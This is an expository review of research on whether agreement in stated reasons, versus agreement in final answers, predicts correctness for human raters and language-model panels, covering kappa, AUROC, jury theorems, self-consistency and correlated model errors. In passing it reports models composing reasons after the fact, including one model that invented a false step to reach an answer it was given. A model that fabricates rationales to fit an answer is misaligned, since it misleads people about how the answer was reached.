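# Whether agreement on stated reasons predicts correctness better than agreement on final answers

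## The question and the terms it needs

When several people or AI models answer the same question, those relying on them usually treat agreement among the answers as evidence that the shared answer is right. Patients seek second opinions for this reason, appeal courts sit in groups, and developers of language models run one question many times and keep the most common answer. Those answering often give reasons too, in a doctor's notes, a judge's opinion or a model's written working. It is not obvious whether agreement on these reasons or agreement on the answers better predicts that the answer is right. A *panel* here is any group that answers the same question, including repeated samples from a single model. A *rationale* is the set of reasons a panel member states.

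*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a panel of three language-model agents that all recommended atropine for a heartbeat slow enough to cause symptoms. The recommendation is correct, but the agents' rationales name three different drug targets. One agent said atropine stimulates the beta-1 receptors through which adrenaline speeds the heart. Another said it blocks the M2 muscarinic receptors through which the vagus nerve slows the heart. The third said it inhibits acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that clears away the vagus nerve's chemical messenger. At most one of these accounts can be true, and standard pharmacology supports the M2 one. Inhibiting the enzyme would slow the heart further, so the third agent's rationale counts against its own answer.

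In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) give a reason to trust the recommendation in this output less. They argue that when an answer rests on knowledge, the rationales will cite the same mechanism. When it rests on an error common to every sample, there is no real mechanism to cite, so the model makes up a new justification each time. But there is an older intuition that an answer deserves more confidence when several different ways of thinking lead to it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) compared their method to this human experience in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, which introduced sampling a model several times and taking the most common answer.

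These ideas conflict less than they seem to, because reasons can differ without being incompatible, as when two valid methods solve the same algebra problem. Three incompatible drug targets cannot all be correct, yet the atropine panel gave incompatible reasons and still reached the right answer. A model may have learned from its training text that atropine is the first-line treatment and composed the mechanism afterwards. In that case, the stated reasons did not produce the answer, and their disagreement is weak evidence against it.

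### Four combinations

Two raters' answers can match or differ, and so can their reasons. All four combinations occur in a single item that Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Agree, Disagree, Explain* from a test of natural language inference. Raters read a short text and decide whether it makes a statement true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In this item, the text describes an author who began with some hunches about what can go wrong in agency management and what evidence would support or contradict them. The statement is that the hunches weren't realistic. The table compares four of the raters in pairs.

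| | Same kind of reason | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | Raters 4 and 7 both chose contradiction, and both inferred from background knowledge that the hunches were probably sound. | Raters 7 and 8 both chose contradiction. Rater 7 pointed to the author's evidence; rater 8 pointed out that the text never calls the hunches unrealistic. |
| **Different answers** | Raters 1 and 8 both relied on the text's silence. Rater 1 took silence to mean neutral, rater 8 contradiction. | Rater 1 chose neutral because the text is silent; rater 7 chose contradiction because of the evidence. |

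Whether two raters gave the same kind of reason depends on the categories used. Rater 4 wrote that people who plan to write about a topic probably know something about it. Rater 7 gave a slightly different reason, and a finer scheme would have put the two reasons in separate categories.

Raters give the same answer for different reasons often enough to take seriously, and this is the combination that matters most for trust. In an example from *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and raters judge the statement "I'm so sick of summer." Two raters chose contradiction, one because the speaker was talking about winter and the other because someone who hates dead foliage presumably loves summer. A later version of the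 study, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), counts 16 such items among 122, about 13%. Hong and colleagues get much higher figures by sorting each explanation into one of eight categories and comparing raters pair by pair. Where all four raters gave the same label, the explanations fell into different categories for 24% of pairs in one dataset and 38% in the other. The 13% figure also comes from the second dataset, so much of the gap between 13% and 38% is due to how strictly each study defines a different reason.

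The same thing happens within one person. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people judge each statement against a caption and later against the photograph it described. They then compared 850 pairs of explanations, taken from the statements on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted. In 234 pairs the rater kept both label and reason, in 157 the rater kept the label but changed the reason, and in 414 both changed. Only a few raters changed the label and kept the reason. Of the 391 pairs with a constant label and a classifiable reason, then, 40% rested on a new reason, and a count of labels would have recorded no change at all. (The evidence did change between the two sittings, so this is no estimate of how often two people reading the same text would differ.)

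### Agreeing and being right

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Both call the same 6 recordings abnormal and the same 11 normal, so they agree on 17 of 20, or 85%. One of them uses "abnormal" for 30% of recordings and the other for 45%. If each had handed out labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the recordings. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they actually covered:

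(0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The correction for chance can be large. If one obstetrician had called a single recording abnormal and the other had called two others abnormal, they would again have agreed on 17 of 20, but chance agreement would have been 86% and kappa just below 0. This matters when comparing agreement on answers with agreement on reasons, because a scheme with three labels and a scheme with eight categories of reason have different chance levels, so 76% agreement on one is not comparable with 76% on the other.

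The formula does not include the condition of the fetus, so two obstetricians who had learned the same mistaken rule could score a perfect 1 while misreading the same recordings. In everyday research usage, *reliability* means that raters agree, and *validity* means that they are right. (Statisticians, including Vanbelle and colleagues, use "reliability" more narrowly, for a test's ability to tell patients apart.) High reliability does not guarantee validity, but low reliability does limit it, since two people who give different answers to a question with one right answer cannot both be right.

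*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) shows how often consistent answers can be wrong. It tests Jev, a model that picks one candidate from a menu, by presenting each question eight times with the menu reordered. Two versions of Jev picked the same candidate all eight times on 57.7–59.1% of the questions, and 36.7–37.9% of those consistent answers were wrong. The language models in the same test did better, with 17.8–21.5% of their consistent answers wrong.

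### Measuring a warning

Kappa therefore cannot show whether agreement predicts correctness. That requires an *error signal*, a quantity that anyone can compute without knowing the right answer and that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. Two candidates are the share of a panel that voted for the winning answer and the similarity of the rationales.

The usual score for such a signal is the *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. For example, panels of three might give five answers, of which three are right, with 3, 3 and 2 votes, and two are wrong, with 3 and 2 votes. Of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has more votes in two, the votes tie in three, and the wrong answer has more in one. The AUROC is (2 + 1.5) / 6, or about 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is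 perfect. Some papers, such as *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), define it equivalently as the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The AUROC measures only ranking, so many errors can remain despite a respectable score if errors are common to begin with.

By this measure, disagreement on answers is already a useful warning, whatever the rationales contain. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the spread across groups to predict errors. This method reached an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues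 (2026) had three agents vote on US medical licensing exam questions, read a summary of one another's analyses, and vote again. When the final vote was unanimous, the answer was right in 81–94% of cases if the first vote had also been unanimous, but in only 58–63% if it had split two to one.

A unanimous panel gives no such warning. If every answer is unanimous, right and wrong answers tie on vote share, and the AUROC of the vote is exactly 0.5. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues took eight samples per question on a medical benchmark and found 746 questions with immediate unanimity. The unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of them, and no rule based on counting votes could have picked out those 100. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that agreement can be high and wrong only if one specific wrong answer attracts the votes. Random slips would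 scatter over several wrong options, so a unanimous error needs a common cause, such as a misconception in the training data or an ambiguous sentence that every rater reads the same way. In these cases, the reasons might reveal something that the answers do not.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

"Agreement on reasons predicts correctness better than agreement on answers" can mean two things. The *stand-alone claim* is that agreement on reasons is the better signal for someone who can see only one of the two. The *added-information claim* is that agreement on reasons helps predict correctness even for someone who already knows how the panel voted. People often present evidence for one claim as evidence for the other, but one can be true when the other is false. In an invented example, a panel answers 100 questions, and its majority answer is right on 80 of them.

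| | Right, reasons match | Right, reasons differ | Wrong, reasons match | Wrong, reasons differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote | 48 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Split vote | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Used alone, the vote has an AUROC of 0.70 and agreement on reasons only 0.575, so the stand-alone claim is false for this panel. But the top row shows that the added-information claim is true for unanimous answers, where help is most needed. These are right 89% of the time (64 of 72), rising to 96% (48 of 50) when the reasons also match and dropping to 73% (16 of 22) when they differ. Setting aside the unanimous answers with differing reasons catches 6 of the 8 errors but also flags 16 right answers, possibly including the atropine recommendation.

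It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a measure of reasons with information that the vote already provides. People who give different answers usually give different reasons, so the measure may only reproduce the vote. If it did so perfectly, it would score the same 0.70 in this example and add nothing. Even a measure that scored higher than the vote could do so entirely because of questions on which people gave different answers. To test whether reasons add information about unanimous errors, we have to hold the vote fixed, most simply by looking only at unanimous questions.

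Agreement on reasons could predict correctness better than agreement on final answers. In one of the datasets that Hong and colleagues examined, pairs of raters gave the same category of reason 62% of the time when all four labels matched and 54% of the time when the labels split three ways. The reasons tracked the labels only loosely, so they varied in ways the labels didn't, but these figures don't show whether that variation is related to correctness. Nguyen and colleagues found that a second signal separated safer answers from riskier ones even when the final votes were identical, but that signal was an earlier vote, not a comparison of reasons.

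### What counts as correct

An AUROC requires someone to have marked each answer right or wrong, and the marking means something different in each field.

For human raters, the standard of correctness is a reference label, which typically comes from earlier raters, so it is itself a product of agreement and can change. Riedler and colleagues began with 225 statements whose existing label was neutral. When five new people judged them against the same captions, the majority label for 31 became entailment. Jiang and colleagues included 12 items on which all five original raters had agreed, to catch careless workers. The original label remained the most popular on all 12, but many of the new raters chose other labels and gave legitimate explanations for them. In one item, raters had to judge whether thousands of people come to see some wax models on display in a museum. The original raters had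 all said that the text doesn't settle this, while some of the new ones argued that museums generally draw crowds. Scoring those raters as wrong penalizes a sensible reading. It also makes the test circular, because it uses agreement among one set of raters to judge whether agreement among another set is trustworthy.

Evaluations usually compare a model's answers with an answer key. Marking is mechanical for multiple-choice questions, although the key may contain errors. Free-text answers need a rule for deciding whether they match the key. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) marks an answer correct only if it and the reference answer entail each other, meaning that the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered 1 October 1998, and the reference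 answer gave only the year. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so a literal application of this strict two-way rule would mark the more precise answer wrong.

Researchers who study courts have no answer key to check rulings against. A higher court can reverse a ruling, but the reversal is another panel's judgment, and lawyers may still dispute which court was right about the law. Researchers can measure how often judges agree on an outcome and on the reasons for it, but to compute an error rate they must first choose a proxy for correctness and defend that choice.

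## Finding out how much agreement on answers tells you

The case for trusting a majority rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each member of a panel answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these conditions, according to *Condorcet's jury theorem*, the majority is right more often as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For an odd number K of members, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, write the majority's accuracy as

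P = Σ C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j), summed over every j from (K + 1)/2 to K.

Each term is the chance that exactly j members are right, and C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose those j. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three and 90% of the time on a panel of nine. The effect reverses when p is below 0.5. If p is 0.4, the majority on a panel of nine is right only 27% of the time.

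Unanimity should be even stronger evidence that an answer is correct. Nine independent members with p = 0.7 are all right 4% of the time and all wrong 0.002% of the time, so about one unanimous answer in 2,000 would be wrong.

This calculation fails when samples share errors. For example, a model could be right 70% of the time overall because it has a 90% chance of being right on three quarters of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Nine samples on any one question are still independent, but their majority answer is right on only about 75% of questions, and more samples will not raise that figure. One in four unanimous answers is wrong, because the samples tend to be wrong on the same questions.

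Yu and colleagues summarize the loss as an effective number of votes, K / (1 + (K − 1)c), where K is the number of votes and c is the correlation between members' correctness across questions. In the example c is 0.57, so nine votes carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and adding more votes cannot raise the effective number above 1/c, or about 1.75. The effective number measures information and does not predict the majority's exact accuracy. Jury theorems that allow for correlated votes go back at least to Ladha, according to *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

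### Asking one model many times

*Self-consistency* applies the jury argument to a single model by sampling it repeatedly and keeping the most common answer. The vote doesn't use the reasoning that the model writes out each time. Wang and colleagues expected the method to work because correct reasoning, however varied, should lead to the same answer more often than faulty reasoning. With 40 samples, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school maths problems, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on a test of common sense.

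The method backfires when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a single sample is right 30% of the time and a vote of 64 samples about 3%. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens to two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose by 3 to 4 points, because a few large gains outweighed many losses. Where agreement was highest, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, when guessing would score 25%. (Llama reached that level of agreement on few questions, so its figure is imprecise.)

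Larger models have the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computing course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, reached that level of agreement in 59% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 28% of those. Agreement predicted correctness in all twelve comparisons, but weakly, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59.

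Some of this agreement depended on where the options appeared. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them. The participants also didn't record which version of each model they had used, though Ding's own smaller rerun again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than the mini model and no more accurate. Newer models do better, but about one in five consistent answers was still wrong for the language models tested alongside Jev in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*.

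### Errors that repeat on every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that voting cannot detect because the model's answers all agree. They took a model's default answer to a question and 15 further samples, and called the result a *self-consistent error* if all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions for nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Larger models therefore make fewer errors, but a greater share of those errors are ones that voting cannot detect.

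Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing detectors could distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the range of their AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

| What the detector uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings across samples (semantic entropy) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
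| The model's own verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The first row follows almost from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has no spread, and some right answers have a little, so a detector that looks for spread will rank the errors as safer. The other rows are more informative because those detectors do not count votes and still lose accuracy. The trained classifiers lose the least, but they need labelled examples and access to the model's internals. None of the five compares the reasons behind the samples.

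### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Tan and colleagues left the cause of these errors open. The cause is hard to find by comparing different models, because they differ in size, training data and much else. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models whose written reasoning can be switched on or off while the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay the same. The study tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off, and four other models for comparison. Each of the eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. Three of the five benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) contain open-ended maths problems. The other two are multiple choice, with four options per question in GPQA Diamond and ten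 in MMLU-Pro.

Althoubi's main measure is the *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random from the samples on one problem are the same. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the different wrong answers.

Suppose that three of eight samples are right and the other five give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. Only 12 repeats, so C = (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3, and 12 ties with the right answer at three votes each. If the five wrong answers were all different, C would be 0 and the right answer would win with three votes. If all five were 12, C would be 1 and the right answer would lose. The model is right equally often in all three cases, so the different results come only from how often its wrong answers match.

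The table gives the average index for each benchmark, computed over problems with at least two wrong samples. It also gives the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, which Althoubi calls the danger zone. Each cell shows the value with reasoning off, then on.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Danger zone, 8B | Danger zone, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
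| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If turning reasoning on had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons are not fully independent, and only six of the rises are clearly distinguishable from zero on their own, so the main evidence is that all ten went in the same direction. With reasoning on, a model gets fewer problems wrong, and the index might rise only because the remaining problems are those that attract a single wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that each model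 got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that still had enough problems, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 originally.

The danger zone, by contrast, shrank from 37% of problems to 14% on average. When most samples are right, the vote is right no matter how the wrong answers are distributed, so their distribution matters only inside this zone, and only for problems where at least one sample is right. Reasoning makes voting less able to correct errors but also leaves fewer problems that need correcting, and the two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors both for the four configurations with reasoning and for the four without.

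Althoubi attributes the failure of agreement, which Bahuguna could not explain, to concentrated errors. This can be only a partial explanation, because Bahuguna's two models had no such reasoning mode. The concentration may come from training. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *BODHI* that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers explored fewer distinct lines of reasoning than models that learned from another model's outputs.

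Agreement on final answers remained a good signal of error in Althoubi's data, and agreement on reasons has to beat it. Over the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC for the smaller Qwen3 was 0.87 with reasoning off and 0.81 with it on. For the larger Qwen3, the scores were 0.89 and 0.83. Pooling the benchmarks probably inflates these scores, since easy benchmarks have both more agreement and more right answers. On GPQA Diamond alone, all four scores lie between 0.73 and 0.78. Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting votes by the models' confidence, testing each on every model and benchmark, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain count.

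### Whether different models make different mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a panel of them can correct the errors of any one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (random choice would give 33%) and 42% of the time on the other (random choice would give 13%). More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for a common developer or a similar size.

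Later studies of particular panels had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with roughly 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for effective votes, those three models count as about 1.2 votes.

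In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 natural language inference items, and their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same label on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%), compared with the 99.99% expected from independent voting. Kohli counted the majority label of 100 human raters as correct and deliberately included many items on which those raters disagreed, so some of the 29 unanimous errors may be defensible readings. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a smaller loss in a panel of ten, whose votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They also found that errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

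Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

An accurate second model helps more than an unrelated one. With both error rates at 20% and ρ at 0.36, the expected rate of shared error is 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, while halving both error rates at the original ρ reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. Between within-family and cross-family pairs, the measured rate of shared error fell from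 9.8% to 8.9% by that method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

The strongest evidence for mixed panels comes from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different families answered each problem once. Their vote scored 70.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, compared with 43.3% for 32 samples of a single model. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% on GPQA Diamond and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Liu's explanation is that wrong answers to open-ended maths problems vary, while multiple-choice options and common scientific misconceptions lead models to the same wrong answers. The GPQA figure needs caution because the panel scored only 36.9% overall, while the far smaller Qwen3-8B scored 51% on the same questions in Althoubi's study, even without reasoning.

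Tan and colleagues also found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were self-consistent errors for Llama3.1-70B. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues report, which covers only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. A second model often exposes an error by disagreeing, but when it agrees, both models may be making the same error.

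### Measuring it on your own panel

Published rates of unanimous error run from 0.5% to more than 30%, depending on the task and the panel, so it is better to measure the rate directly. To do this, you can collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones the panel will face. You can then put them to the panel exactly as in real use, with the same models, prompts and number of samples, shuffling any multiple-choice options between samples, and count how many of the unanimous answers are wrong.

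If a panel is unanimous on 120 of 200 questions and wrong on 12 of those, its unanimous error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 17%. Even if none of the 120 were wrong, the true rate could be as high as 2.5% (a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of cases). Calculating the error rate for each split of the vote shows how much more to trust a unanimous answer than a divided one.

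The answer key needs checking too, because its mistakes will look like unanimous errors by the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 tested models got wrong, in some cases because the test itself was faulty. For *BioEVAL* (2026), Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues had experts re-examine 40 bioengineering questions, drawn from those that were easiest and hardest for models. The experts, who did not know which group each question came from, flagged 21 for revision or removal. Hiding the groups is a precaution worth copying, since a reviewer who rechecks only the panel's apparent errors can lower its measured error rate but never raise it.

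Twelve errors are enough to estimate the error rate roughly but too few to show whether a second signal can identify them. Testing agreement on reasons would need more questions and a saved rationale for every answer.

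## Working out when reasons can add information

Collecting and comparing rationales takes effort, so it helps to work out beforehand what a match between them could reveal. Bayes' rule, which turns the frequency of a clue among right and wrong answers into the probability of error once the clue appears, gives the condition. Take only unanimous answers, so that the vote is the same throughout, and let w be the share of them that are wrong. Let m_R be the share of right answers for which the panel's reasons match, and m_W the same share for wrong answers. The error rate among answers with matching reasons is then

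P(wrong | match) = w × m_W / (w × m_W + (1 − w) × m_R).

For answers with differing reasons, 1 − m_W and 1 − m_R take the place of m_W and m_R.

Wang and colleagues found in *Unanimously Wrong* that 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong, so let w be 13.4%. Suppose that reasons match for 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones (both rates are invented). Of 1,000 unanimous answers, 866 are right and 134 wrong. Reasons match for 693 right answers and 67 wrong ones, an error rate of 67 / 760, or 8.8%. They differ for 173 right answers and 67 wrong ones, an error rate of 67 / 240, or 27.9%.

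The AUROC follows from the same two rates. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, the chance that only the right one has matching reasons is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The chance of a tie is 0.50, which counts half, so the AUROC is 0.65. In general it is 0.5 + (m_R − m_W) / 2, and the signal disappears or reverses as m_W rises:

| Reasons match, right answers | Reasons match, wrong answers | Error rate if they match | Error rate if they differ | AUROC |
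|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.65 |
| 80% | 80% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 90% | 14.8% | 7.2% | 0.45 |

In the second row, the panel gives matching reasons four times out of five, but the match adds no information about whether an answer is correct. In the third row, answers with matching reasons are less likely to be correct than answers without them.

Odds make it easier to see how much a single observation is worth. Matching reasons multiply the odds of error by m_W / m_R, which is 0.625 in the first row, and differing reasons multiply them by (1 − m_W) / (1 − m_R), which is 2.5. Differing reasons are the stronger evidence here because they are unusual for right answers. The multipliers and the AUROC of 0.65 stay the same whatever the initial error rate, but their practical value depends on it. If 30% of unanimous answers are wrong, differing reasons raise the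 error rate to 52%. If 0.5% are wrong, they raise it only to 1.2%, and a reviewer checking the answers with differing reasons would look through about 80 right answers to find each error.

An earlier Bayesian method, Becker and Soatto's *Cycles of Thought* (2024), sampled several explanations from a model and weighted each by the model's estimate of how well it followed from the question. It then took the weighted average of the answer probabilities that the model gave after reading each explanation. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this average separated right from wrong answers better than four other confidence scores. But if every explanation leads the model firmly to the same answer, the average is close to 1 even when the explanations contradict one another, so catching unanimous errors requires comparing the explanations with each other.

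### Where the match rates come from

Wang and colleagues argue that panel members who know the answer can cite the same mechanism, while those who share an error have no common mechanism to cite. If they are right, m_R will be higher than m_W. This holds only if right answers have one obvious reason behind them and wrong answers have many possible ones.

Factual questions are more likely than maths problems to meet the first condition. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, report that the models they tested solved maths problems in structurally different ways, such as calculating step by step or estimating first and then checking. On questions that mainly required looking up facts, the models' reasoning often took much the same form. An m_R of 80% is therefore more plausible for pharmacology than for algebra.

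The second condition holds at least some of the time. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to generate several distinct misconceptions behind each wrong answer that a simulated school pupil had given. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3 to taste a stew, and 12 are left. The package held 10 spoons, but the pupil answered 4. A pupil could get 4 by subtracting both other numbers from 12 without thinking about what happened. Another could correctly subtract the husband's 5 spoons but then subtract the 3 used ones instead of adding them back. Both would write 12 − 5 − 3, for different reasons.

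The same problem also shows what can happen when a model starts from the answer. Ikram and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the answer 4 and asked it to reason like a pupil who had made one mistake. The model set up the equation correctly, found 10, and then added that "the package size was 10 − 6 = 4". It had been told which answer to reach, so the example shows only that a model can adjust its reasons to fit an answer. If every model on a panel composes its reasons this way, how well they match depends on how many plausible justifications the answer has, and need not depend on whether the answer is correct. The match rates would then tend towards equality, as in the second row of the table. Equality isn't certain, because the true explanation may have appeared in a model's training data more often than any false one, leading the model to repeat it more consistently.

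A shared misconception raises m_W because it supplies a reason along with the wrong answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from a mathematics competition. The problem is to find the sum of all the radii at which a circle with a fixed centre touches a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Of 32 samples from Qwen3-8B, nine answered 9 because they kept only the smallest distance from the centre to the curve. Four answered 41 because they treated the larger distance as the smallest. Six answered 0 because they found one of the radii, also allowed its negative, and added the two values.

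Liu and colleagues then had a language model compare pairs of wrong solutions to 127 competition problems. In 94% of the problems, two solutions with the same wrong answer were more likely to contain the same basic error than two with different wrong answers. Solutions with the same wrong answer also used more similar wording. This is good evidence that solutions with the same wrong answer often share the reasoning behind it, but it doesn't show whether m_W exceeds m_R, because the comparison left out right answers. Every problem also had at least two different wrong answers, so there were no cases where all the solutions agreed on the same wrong answer.

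The signal is probably less reliable for unanimous errors than for errors in general, because unanimous errors need a common cause and a misconception is an obvious candidate. Suppose that reasons match for 95% of the unanimous errors that come from misconceptions and for 30% of the rest. If misconceptions cause half of these errors, m_W is about 63%, so matching reasons are still a good sign when m_R is 80%. If misconceptions cause more than 77% of them, m_W exceeds 80% and matching reasons become a sign of error.

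Althoubi found that the probability the smaller Qwen3 model assigned to its own answer predicted correctness with reasoning switched off but error with it switched on. Agreement on reasons could reverse in the same way, so anyone using it should check again whether it predicts correctness or error after changing the model or how the model reasons.

### The case for different reasons

Philosophers of science have long held that different reasons support a conclusion better than one reason repeated. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier define the thesis as the claim that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. For a panel, this means that differing reasons should often raise confidence in a unanimous answer.

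*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a case with ten suspects and several witnesses, each as likely to be lying as telling the truth, who all independently name Smith. If all ten suspects are equally likely to be guilty at the start and a liar names an innocent one at random, one witness makes Smith's guilt 50% likely, two make it 90% likely and three make it 99% likely. If the second and third witnesses merely repeat the first, the figure stays at 50%. Identical stories can be a sign of such copying. Similarly, eight rationales that all rely on the same mistaken textbook passage are no better evidence than one.

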